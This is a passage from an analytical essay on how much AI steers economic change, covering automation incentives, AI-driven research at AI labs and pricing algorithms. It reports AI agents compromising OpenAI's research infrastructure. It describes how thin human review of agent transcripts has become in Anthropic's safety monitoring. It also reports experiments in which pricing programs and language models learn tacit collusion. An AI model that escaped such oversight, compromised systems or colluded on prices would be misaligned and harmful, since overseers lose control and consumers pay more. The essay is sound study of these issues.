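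Timaite and Castelle go further and treat agency as something people attribute to one another, so that it depends partly on the observer. They therefore reject describing AI systems as having "more" or "less" of it. Their view works well for accountability, which does depend on other people. They mention that California licensed driverless cars to act within certain limits and later withdrew a licence, without having to decide what the cars really were. The view works less well for changes that nobody notices. If the owner still thinks of the program as a calculator, she attributes no agency to it, even though it has dropped bread from the calculation. To describe that change, we need to know who forms and chooses the plans, whatever anyone believes about it.

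In this theory too, AI continues an old pattern, since clocks and account books long ago became part of how people make decisions. Unlike these earlier tools, an AI system can take over much of the flexibility in a decision while people remain accountable for it.

### Trajectories

Most economists of innovation give people a larger role. The economist Giovanni Dosi argued in 1982 that engineers in a field come to agree on which problems matter and what a good solution looks like. They then improve the technology along a *technological trajectory*, such as making it faster or smaller, and largely stop seeing the alternatives. Commercial and political interests have the most influence while several approaches are still competing. Once engineers have settled on one, switching can be expensive, even if another approach would have been better.

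AI has followed such a path. Companies developed graphics chips for video games, and researchers found that the chips were very good at the calculations that neural networks need. This made neural networks cheaper to improve than approaches that ran badly on the chips, and their success attracted money for more chips of the same type. People made every decision along the way, but hardly any of those who bought the early games can have meant to influence AI research. A trajectory can therefore involve a lot of unintended drift.

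### The price effect and the market-size effect

Dosi explains why technology keeps to a path better than he explains which one. *Directed technical change* is a theory of how profit influences which path technology takes. In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) identifies two main forces. The *price effect* encourages inventions that help produce expensive goods, and so favours scarce workers or materials. The *market-size effect* encourages inventions that many people can use, and so favours abundant workers or materials.

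Suppose a software company can write a program for either pastry cooks or cake-factory workers. Either program would help each user make 100 more cakes a year, and the company can charge half of what the extra cakes sell for. A hand-made cake sells for 6 euros and a factory cake for 2, so the company would earn 300 euros a year from each cook and 100 from each factory worker. This incentive to serve the makers of the more expensive product is the price effect. But there are 1,000 cooks and 4,000 factory workers, and the incentive to serve the larger group is the market-size effect. The company would earn 300,000 euros a year from the cooks and 400,000 from the factory workers, so it writes the program for factories.

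Now suppose the number of pastry cooks doubles to 2,000. More hand-made cakes reach the shops and their price falls. If customers readily buy them instead of factory cakes, the price may fall only to 5 euros. The program for cooks would then earn 500,000 euros, and the company will write that one instead. If people want hand-made cakes only for weddings, the price might fall to 2.50. The program would then earn 250,000, less than before, even though it has twice as many possible users. (The example keeps the price of factory cakes fixed to save arithmetic.)

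The *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how readily one thing replaces another, determines which of these cases applies. Acemoglu (2016) says in the lecture slides *Directed Technological Change* that the market-size effect will often be stronger.

The theory has an odd implication for AI, because AI agents also use technology. If a food wholesaler that used to deal with 500 human buyers now deals with 20 of them and 5,000 agents, the market-size effect favours catalogues and contracts that agents can process quickly, even if people can barely read them. Each improvement of this kind makes it harder for a human buyer to return. The price effect could help people, though. If a scarcity of human judgement limits production, anyone who can supply technology that makes that judgement more productive will be able to charge a lot for it.

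### Whether incentives tilt AI towards automation

Acemoglu has argued for years, often with the economists Pascual Restrepo and Simon Johnson, that companies direct technology too much towards automation. He claims that developers have some choice between replacing workers in existing tasks and creating new tasks for them, and that the most profitable choice isn't always best for society. If both claims are true, markets can produce too much automation even when every company acts sensibly.

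Taxes are one of the reasons. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent, but equipment and software at about 5 percent. Suppose a worker would do a job for 40,000 dollars a year, and software would do it equally well for 44,000. With a 25 percent tax on the wage and a 5 percent tax on the software, the worker costs the company 50,000 dollars and the software costs 46,200. The company saves 3,800 dollars by choosing the software, but society uses 4,000 dollars' worth of extra resources to do the same job.

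Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, apply the argument to AI. They name three failures that may lead to underinvestment in AI that helps workers: the incentives of firms and developers, path dependence (earlier choices making later ones cheaper or more expensive, as on Dosi's trajectories), and an ideology that favours automation. They consider nine kinds of policy, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement, public investment in health care and education, and property rights for workers in their own expertise.

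A summary of the proposal *Building pro-worker AI* defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. At an event reported by The Hamilton Project, Acemoglu distinguished five types of technology. In a grocery shop, a faster scanner makes a cashier more productive, a better fridge makes capital more productive, and a self-service till automates the cashier's job. A program levels expertise if it lets a new assistant judge cheese as well as an experienced one. Equipment that lets staff test food for a customer's allergies would create a new task. Acemoglu said that only new tasks are unambiguously good for workers, and warned that "this is not the direction that AI is going".

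MIT Sloan reports that much of companies' current use of AI aims to do existing tasks faster, more cheaply or with fewer people. Figures Anthropic published in September 2025 suggest that when businesses used its models through their own software, they handed over the whole task about three quarters of the time instead of working on it with the model. But handing over tasks isn't the same as replacing workers, since a manager who hands over a report may use the time to visit suppliers. Widespread automation also doesn't prove that companies automate too much. Showing that would require a comparison with the technologies they would have developed under better incentives, which nobody can observe directly.

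In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans attacks the goal itself. He shares the wish for technology that makes incomes more equal, but says he doesn't know what "pro-worker AI" is, even after reading a paper that claims to explain it. His main point, as reported in AEI's *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy* (2026), is that expertise is valuable partly because not everyone has it. The cheese program, for example, makes new assistants more useful and may raise their pay, but the experienced buyer can no longer charge for knowing what they don't. This makes it hard to say whether the program is pro-worker without specifying which worker is meant.

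Acemoglu's five types partly answer Gans's objection, since he doesn't count levelling expertise as clearly good for workers. But the objection may also apply to new tasks. If AI also makes the allergy test easy to learn, the staff who do it may earn little more than before. Gans's objection doesn't apply to the claim that taxes favour software over people. Such a bias would be worth correcting even if nobody could define "pro-worker".

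AEI also doubts that governments can steer technology, because technology's effects on jobs come from millions of decisions by businesses and are hard to predict. This is close to Winner's idea of drift, which AEI uses as a reason not to intervene. The argument is good against a ministry that tries to pick the right AI products, but weaker against changing a tax, because legislators voted for the existing tax and it already influences those business decisions.

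If the theory of directed technical change is roughly right, people do influence the direction of technology, but some have far more influence than others. Acemoglu and Johnson's book *Power and Progress* (2023) argues that the direction tends to follow the ideas of whoever is powerful, unless others can organise against them. A software company, its investors, the retail chains that are its customers and the legislators who set the taxes all have a large part in deciding whether the next invention will be a self-service till or an allergy test, while a cashier has none. The tool view can therefore be right that human goals steer the development of AI, even though the cashier's goals are not among them.

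## AI in research and invention

Customers, investors and managers can choose only among the options in front of them, and tax policy is limited in the same way. A tax change can make an allergy test more profitable than a self-service till only if someone has thought of the test. An evolutionary account of the economy therefore depends heavily on where new variants, such as new products, come from. A program that invents things could affect what every shop sells in ten years' time, a much wider effect than setting the price of milk in one shop.

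Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, argued that AI might greatly increase the efficiency of the existing economy, but might have an even larger effect as a general-purpose "method of invention". Hybrid corn breeding, which the economist Zvi Griliches studied in the 1950s, is an older example of such a method. A better plough helps farmers grow corn, but hybrid breeding let seed companies keep producing new varieties, each suited to a particular district.

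Cockburn and colleagues expected companies to race for control of large datasets and the algorithms that make predictions from them, and suggested policies to encourage sharing. So a method of invention can change who gets to invent, even if it only makes predictions. In 2018 AI mostly offered researchers predictions, such as estimates of which of a million molecules were worth testing in a laboratory. Language models can now also write candidate solutions, at least when the solution is text or code.

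A method of invention can still be a tool, as a microscope is. Dividing research into four jobs helps show what AI changes: choosing the problem, proposing solutions, testing them, and deciding what to keep. In evolutionary terms, proposing solutions corresponds to variation, testing to selection, and deciding what to keep to retention. Choosing the problem has no counterpart in biological evolution, because no one decides which problems organisms should solve.

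### Search with a human-written evaluator

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, divides these jobs clearly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system that maintains a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model changes some of the better programs to create new ones. An *evaluator*, typically code that the user provides, then scores them.

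Suppose the grocery chain wants a program that plans deliveries to its 40 shops. A programmer describes the task and writes a simple starting program and an evaluator that simulates a month of deliveries and counts the kilometres. The language model then produces 10,000 variants. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper on using the system for calculations on encrypted data, only correct programs with high scores go back into the population. The system also keeps some variety, for example in program length, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

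AI has proposed all but one of the 10,001 programs, but the programmer still has a great deal of influence over which one wins. Suppose program A's routes total 900 kilometres a day and 10 percent of its deliveries are late, while program B's routes total 950 kilometres and 1 percent are late. If the evaluator counts only kilometres, A wins because its total is lower. The programmer can change that result without proposing a route, by adding one line of code that imposes a penalty of 10 kilometres for each percentage point of late deliveries. A then scores 1,000 and B scores 960, so B wins.

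Writing a good evaluator is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. The study compares this with ordinary science, in which many details of an experiment become clear only after it has started. A program that plans deliveries, for example, might save fuel by scheduling them for four in the morning, when nobody is there to unlock the door. The programmer can forbid this, but only after someone checks the schedule and notices the problem.

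The evaluator can also choose only from programs that the language model writes. If two neighbouring shops could share a delivery but no variant includes this, the programmer may never learn of it. The language model therefore has some influence even when the evaluator is fixed, especially if several quite different programs score about equally well.

### Inside the AI companies

The companies that develop AI are now among its heaviest users in research, and they have published figures about their own use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the company, its staff still choose what matters most, which ideas and findings deserve more work, and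 when to expand, pause or release a system. By this account, people still direct the research, although AI agents do much of the proposing and testing.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that this measures how long the agents run, not how much a human researcher would have achieved in the same time. Over six months, humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish.

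OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This fits the claim that people set priorities, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. A decision such as "Drop this project" takes only a few tokens, while the code for a single experiment may take thousands. An agent could therefore influence many decisions even if planning made up little of its output.

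Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the same month, set out a different measure. Anthropic rated its research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work Claude led rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. In more than 90 percent of the work, AI at least "collaborated", meaning that it did large parts of a task under close human direction, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

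Under the definition of "leads", Claude can lead research even if a person chose the problem. For example, a person might write, "Find out why training slows down after the first day, and fix it," and Claude could then lead the work. At the highest level, Claude would identify the problem without human involvement. Anthropic says Claude hasn't reached that level in any area it measured.

Both companies have commercial reasons to present their models as useful and their staff as in control. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, but EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the August figure in mid-October.

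METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but that estimate was also very uncertain.

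METR's findings on how researchers and AI divide the work are fairly close to the companies' own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that researchers remain in control and use AI mostly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's conclusion as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

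Readers cannot check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's conclusions from an earlier staff survey, partly because of its sample size and how the questions were framed.

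### Research without a scoring rule

In the delivery example, a program can count kilometres. Many research questions have no such score, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents handle such questions. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, 3,000 dollars to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

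People chose the problem, and the agents had to propose solutions, test them and decide what was worth keeping. Their hypotheses were much like the authors' initial approaches. They also did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the two papers scored a two and a one on a scale of one to six, and both were clear rejections.

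The agents' main problem was poor judgment. One was supposed to find a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers often criticised the drafts for the same faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

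Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan are the main defenders of the view that AI is a normal technology, so a negative result could suit them. But the team published the reviews, and a second run of one question with an OpenAI model failed in similar ways. The result also didn't fully match the team's expectations. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

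Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind. Much of it may consist of improving a known score, and agents have already beaten human experts at that in several experiments. If so, an AI system with poor judgment could still contribute a great deal to building the next one. Developers have released stronger models since the study, so it is better evidence of which tasks are hard for AI than of how long they will stay hard.

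### Whether AI progress sustains itself

If AI makes AI research more productive, the research produces better AI, which makes the research more productive still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a set of feedback loops. The strength of a loop depends on its *elasticities*, which give the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1 percent change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop shows how much of an improvement comes back as further improvement.

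The product of the two elasticities determines whether successive gains shrink or grow, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI becomes 10 percent better. If the first elasticity is 0.5, research output rises by 5 percent, and if the second is 0.8, this makes AI another 4 percent better. The product is 0.4, so the next two rounds add 1.6 and 0.64 percent, and all the gains together come to about 17 percent. If the first elasticity were 1.5, the product would be 1.2, the first three gains would be 10, 12 and 14.4 percent, and later gains would keep growing.

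Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate from existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they seem to be getting stronger. METR's findings two months later don't contradict this. In the simplified example, a product of 0.5 would eventually double the initial gain, and progress would then stop unless people added something new. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further, saying that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of anything that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion.

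Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI systems might get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. METR's estimate has a similar weakness, because it relies on tasks that are easy to verify. A laboratory's progress on benchmarks could therefore be accelerating while its progress on everything else its customers want is much slower.

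Even a self-sustaining loop of AI research and invention would not determine who steers economic change. People could still direct the process as it accelerated, although they would have less time to do so.

### From proposing to steering

AI can propose most of the new variants without steering innovation. In the case of the delivery program, a person chose the problem and her evaluator determined which variants survived, much as publishers decide which manuscripts to print even though novelists write all of them.

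AI-written proposals have more influence on which research gets done when the people choosing among them are poor judges of quality. Suppose a research foundation receives mostly AI-written applications, and 80 percent of them are for short projects. If the review panel can recognise good work, it may still give most of its money to long projects. If the panel chooses more or less at random, about 80 percent of the projects it funds will be short, matching the mix that AI proposed even though people made every decision.

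Scientific peer review is already partly random. Kirgis and colleagues report that NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Both experiments took place before AI could write a passable paper. Submissions have grown greatly, and more AI-generated ones will strain reviewers further.

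Suppose the foundation funds 10 projects a year and its panel can read 100 applications. If the foundation receives 1,000, it might have a program pick 100 for the panel to read. The program then makes 900 of the 990 rejections. Whether it also steers depends on where its standards come from. If the panel can write them down, as the programmer did with kilometres and late deliveries, the program can apply them to any number of applications. If the panel only says "pick the promising ones", the program supplies most of the standard. The panel could avoid this by reading a random sample of 100, but it would miss most of the best applications.

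Proposals at Anthropic seem to be arriving faster than people can review them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint. Kwa (2026) of METR discusses the company's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argues that this doesn't amount to eight times as much research. But his models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher achieves, a conclusion that others at METR dispute.

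Anthropic's safety monitoring is under similar pressure. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Each week, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity for further automated review, and about 50 of these go to a person. The system flags only one or two transcripts in a thousand, so people see perhaps one in a million this way. They also see the results of the work they assign, so they can still check the research. But software now largely determines which of the agents' actions reach the people responsible for safety.

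AI can also influence which problems people choose to work on. Suppose a food laboratory can either design a lighter milk bottle, which a computer can score for strength and weight, or interview elderly people about why they stop buying fresh food. Each project costs 100,000 euros. The laboratory expects benefits of 150,000 euros from the bottle and 200,000 from the interviews, so it does the interviews. If AI then reduces the cost of the bottle project to 25,000 euros, the same budget pays for four such projects, with expected benefits of 600,000 euros. The laboratory will probably do more packaging projects and fewer interviews.

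In this case AI has changed the direction of research but not who chooses it. Telescopes similarly changed the direction of astronomy by making some questions much easier to answer than others. Someone who sees AI as a tool can accept this example, although it is harder to accept if the easily scored problems are seldom the important ones.

AI would help steer research if people asked it which problems to work on. In a test of choosing the next step in a research session, the best model's choice was judged better than the human's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to a gentic.news summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than choosing a project. But a researcher who finds that the model is usually right about next steps has a reason to ask it about larger decisions, and may eventually stop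 making her own list of problems.

OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, it would be able to generate research questions and conduct experiments with less human supervision. Lo and Zhao have modelled AI systems that direct their own adaptation. People could still set a budget and a broad aim, as the grocery chain did for its AI agent, but we could no longer assume that they chose the research problems.

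They would also still be able to stop the research, as OpenAI has done in part. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, because of evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power used for models of Astra's class fell by a further 59 percent across the training and experiments OpenAI analysed. But researchers shifted much of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline.

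## Pricing algorithms and AI agents in real markets

Setting prices is a much narrower job than research, so it is a good test of the claim that people still do the planning when AI is narrow. A pricing program has one task and a goal that someone wrote down, and economists can compare its prices with those that theory predicts for a competitive market. If even this program can follow a plan that no person formed, keeping AI narrow doesn't guarantee that people do the planning.

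### How two programs can learn to keep prices high

Suppose two shops on opposite sides of a street each buy milk for 0.80 euros a litre and can sell it for either 1.40 or 1.20 euros. The table shows one shop's daily profit, with its sales in brackets.

| | Other shop charges 1.40 | Other shop charges 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges 1.40 | 60 euros (100 litres) | 15 euros (25 litres) |
| Shop charges 1.20 | 72 euros (180 litres) | 42 euros (105 litres) |

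Each of the two shops earns more today by charging 1.20, whatever the other does. If both owners think only about today, they charge 1.20 and earn 42 euros each, which is the competitive outcome. They would each earn 60 euros if both charged 1.40, but agreeing to do so would make them an illegal cartel.

Now each owner installs a program that uses *Q-learning*, a method of finding out by trial and error which action pays best in which situation. Here the situation is the pair of prices the shops charged yesterday. There are four such pairs and two prices to choose from, so the program keeps a table of eight numbers. Each number estimates the profit from today onwards if the program chooses that price in that situation, counting a euro earned tomorrow as 90 cents today. After each day, the program corrects one number:

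new number = (1 − α) × old number + α × (today's profit + δ × best number in the new situation)

Here δ, the value today of a euro earned tomorrow, is 0.9, and α, the learning rate, is, say, 0.1. Suppose the program's number for charging 1.20 after a day when both shops charged 1.40 is 500. It charges 1.20 and earns 72 euros, and the best number in the situation it has now reached is 520. The last bracket is 72 + 0.9 × 520 = 540, so the new number is (1 − 0.1) × 500 + 0.1 × 540 = 504.

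At first both programs choose prices mostly at random, to try every option, and the numbers settle near 570 for the low price and 551 for the high one. As the programs experiment less, they both choose the low price and earn 42 euros a day. Earning 42 euros every day is worth only 420 in total, so the number for the low price falls. Once it drops below 551, the program goes back to charging 1.40. If the other shop still charges 1.20, this earns 15 euros and the program soon returns to 1.20. But the other program's numbers have changed in much the same way, so it may raise its price at about the same time. Then both earn 60 euros a day, which is worth 600.

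Each program still experiments occasionally, so it learns what happens after a price cut. Suppose the other program has learned to answer a cut by charging 1.20 for one day before returning to 1.40. A program that cuts its price gains 12 euros on the first day and loses 18 on the second, a loss equivalent to 16.20 euros on the day of the cut. Its number for cutting settles at 595.80, just below the 600 for leaving the price alone. The programs now keep milk at 1.40 because each would punish the other for a cut, although nobody wrote this rule and they have never exchanged a message.

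With different luck they might have stayed at 1.20, so researchers have to run such programs many times to see what usually happens. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, did this with two simulated firms and 15 possible prices, which gave each program a table of 3,375 numbers. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the result by the *profit gain*:

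(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 percent means full competition, and 100 percent means that the firms earn as much as if a single owner controlled both. The gain was between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the settings. At a gain of 80 percent, the two milk shops would each earn 56.40 euros a day.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In sessions where both had been charging 1.78, the other program then cut its price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods, and the program that had cut first lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits on average. Programs with no memory couldn't retaliate against a price cut, and they priced almost competitively. This is good evidence that the threat of retaliation was keeping prices up. Adding competitors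 lowered the profit gain, but only to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

The study's main weakness was that the programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they change prices every five minutes, though they started to raise prices long before that. Their cooperation also depended on which programs were paired. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with ones they had not trained with, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, though the new pairs recovered most of it in less than a tenth of the original time.

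### Threats or mistakes

Economists have since found faster programs. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer learning method in the same kind of market and found that it could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six months if prices are set every five minutes. In 36 percent of his simulations, the programs had learned to punish price cuts enough to make a one-period cut unprofitable. In the others, a cut would typically have raised profit, but only by some hundredths of a percent.

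Others doubt that the programs collude in the strict sense, which usually means a scheme of rewards and punishments. High prices can have simpler causes. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) models Q-learning mathematically and shows prices locking in once the programs stop experimenting, because they never learn how much they could gain by undercutting. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, programs that experiment enough don't collude, and collusive strategies break down in markets other than the one they were trained in. The survey also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning much for pricing.

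But prices can rise without Q-learning. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler software, which estimates demand and then picks the best price, can reach high prices without any threats. The milk shops illustrate one way this could happen. Suppose both programs raise the price from 1.20 to 1.40 in the same week, and neither accounts for the other shop's price. Each shop's sales fall only from 105 litres to 100, so each program estimates that demand barely responds to price. If only one shop had raised its price, its sales would have fallen to 25 litres.

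Customers pay 1.40 whatever the cause, but the cause matters more to the question of who is planning. A program that has learned to punish price cuts has something like a strategy, while one that misreads its sales figures is just wrong, like a shop scale that reads ten grams too high. The view of AI as a tool can account for a faulty scale. But a shop owner usually learns about one from angry customers, whereas the pricing mistake shows up as higher profits, so she has little reason to look into it and might not want it corrected if she did.

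### German petrol stations

All these programs worked in simulated markets. The best-known evidence from a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), which studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had no list of stations that had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly in several ways within about four weeks. Roughly 30 percent of stations fit this pattern, with most changing around the middle of 2017.

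Comparing these stations directly with the rest could mislead, because a station might buy the software when it already expects higher profits. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a station's head office to predict whether the station itself would adopt. A head office decides for many stations at once, so its decision depends less on conditions at any one of them.

Assad, Clark and colleagues found that margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, rose after fuel stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. Their 2020 working paper put the increase at 28 percent for markets with two stations. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because a station without competitors should also have benefited if the software had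 merely helped stations understand their customers.

Assad and colleagues inferred from prices which sellers had adopted pricing software, so their evidence can't show how the software kept prices up. It might have learned to punish price cuts, or it might just have matched competitors' prices so quickly that nobody gained by cutting. In the second case, a programmer may have written the matching rule, and a person would have formed the plan.

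### Language models as price setters

A language model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice, because its training data already includes a great deal of text about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a market like Calvano's. In each of 300 periods, each copy received past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote plans for later periods, and chose a price. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation or that the competitor was a computer.

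Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and the size of the increase depended on the wording of the instructions. One version included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, while the other included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were clearly higher under the first version, with profits close to those of a monopoly, even though models given that version also answered correctly when asked whether a lower price would increase sales. A shop owner could easily write either sentence without knowing that it would affect prices.

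The models' written plans had some effect on their prices. Fish and colleagues tested this by resetting the simulation to an earlier point and replacing a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then charged more, by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

They repeated the main experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. Profits were a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. GPT-5.2 still tended to price above the competitive level, and their follow-up work also found this tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

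Real competitors will seldom use the same model with the same instructions. When Fish and colleagues gave two firms different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the firm whose instructions included a sentence about selling more charged less and earned more. A firm that notices this has a reason to switch to those instructions, which would lower prices somewhat. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most studies assume nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, and examines which differences between agents matter most. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also studies markets in which sellers use different language models. It is therefore still unclear how much of the laboratory result would hold in real markets.

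### Whose strategy it is

In all these cases the owners' goal is still profit, as it was before they had the software. But if the software learned its own strategy, no person formed the plan to charge 1.40 and respond to a rival's price cut with a cut of its own. In that case, of the five functions, the owner still sets the goal, while the program forms the plan, chooses it, carries it out and judges the daily results.

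Someone who uses a pricing algorithm might not be able to say what its strategy is. Calvano and colleagues could read every number in their programs and still found the strategies hard to summarise, because each one set a separate price for 225 situations and the strategies varied between sessions.

A defender of the tool view can point out that people also keep prices high without an agreement. Two petrol station owners who read each other's price boards may realise that a price war would hurt both. In early laboratory experiments, human sellers often managed this in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in larger groups, although some later studies found more cooperation. High prices alone therefore don't show that anything has changed. But the station owners thought of the idea themselves and could explain it to a judge, whereas the owners of the milk programs could honestly say that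 they had never thought of it.

Such an owner can still be responsible, since she bought the software, keeps the profit, and could have asked how it works. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on delegating pricing, uses a program that developed its strategy beforehand by playing against other programs and no longer learns. Using this program looks more like buying a tool than using a program that is still learning would. The owner could in principle test the strategy before using it, although she still didn't devise it.

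Asking an AI model whether it will collude may not give a seller a reliable answer. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it wouldn't. But ignorance is unlikely to work as a legal excuse for long. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad, an official responsible for criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department's antitrust division, told a conference in May 2026.

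### The case against RealPage

The clearest legal test so far concerns rents. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords daily. The Justice Department sued it in 2024. According to The Star's *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025), the department accused RealPage of letting landlords collude by sharing pricing information with its software, which then recommended rents. ProPublica reports that the department also sued six large landlords, seeking to hold both the software's maker and its users responsible.

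RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. It paid no damages, and Fortune (2025) reports that it did not have to admit wrongdoing. WSOC-TV reports that a North Carolina judge approved the settlement. Under the main terms, as summarised in MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), RealPage will stop using competitors' confidential information to set rents and stop training its models on data from active leases. It must also redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned prices among competitors, and a monitor will check compliance for three years.

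One of the landlords, LivCor, accepted its own judgment in the summer of 2026, according to *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026). The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) defines the sensitive information broadly, to include any past or future data on a particular property that someone could reasonably use to work out rents, supply or demand there.

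The case supports the claim that the law can hold people responsible for how they use pricing software, but it is weaker evidence that they remain in charge of pricing. A haulage company pays when one of its drivers hits a wall, even though the driver was the one steering. Liability gives the owner a reason to take more control, but she may instead decide that insurance is cheaper.

The case also involved people handing over confidential data, whereas the two milk programs see only public prices. Calvano and colleagues point out that such programs leave no trace of an agreement, while competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. They also see an advantage for regulators, who can demand a copy of a program and test how it reacts to a price cut, which they cannot do with a sales manager.

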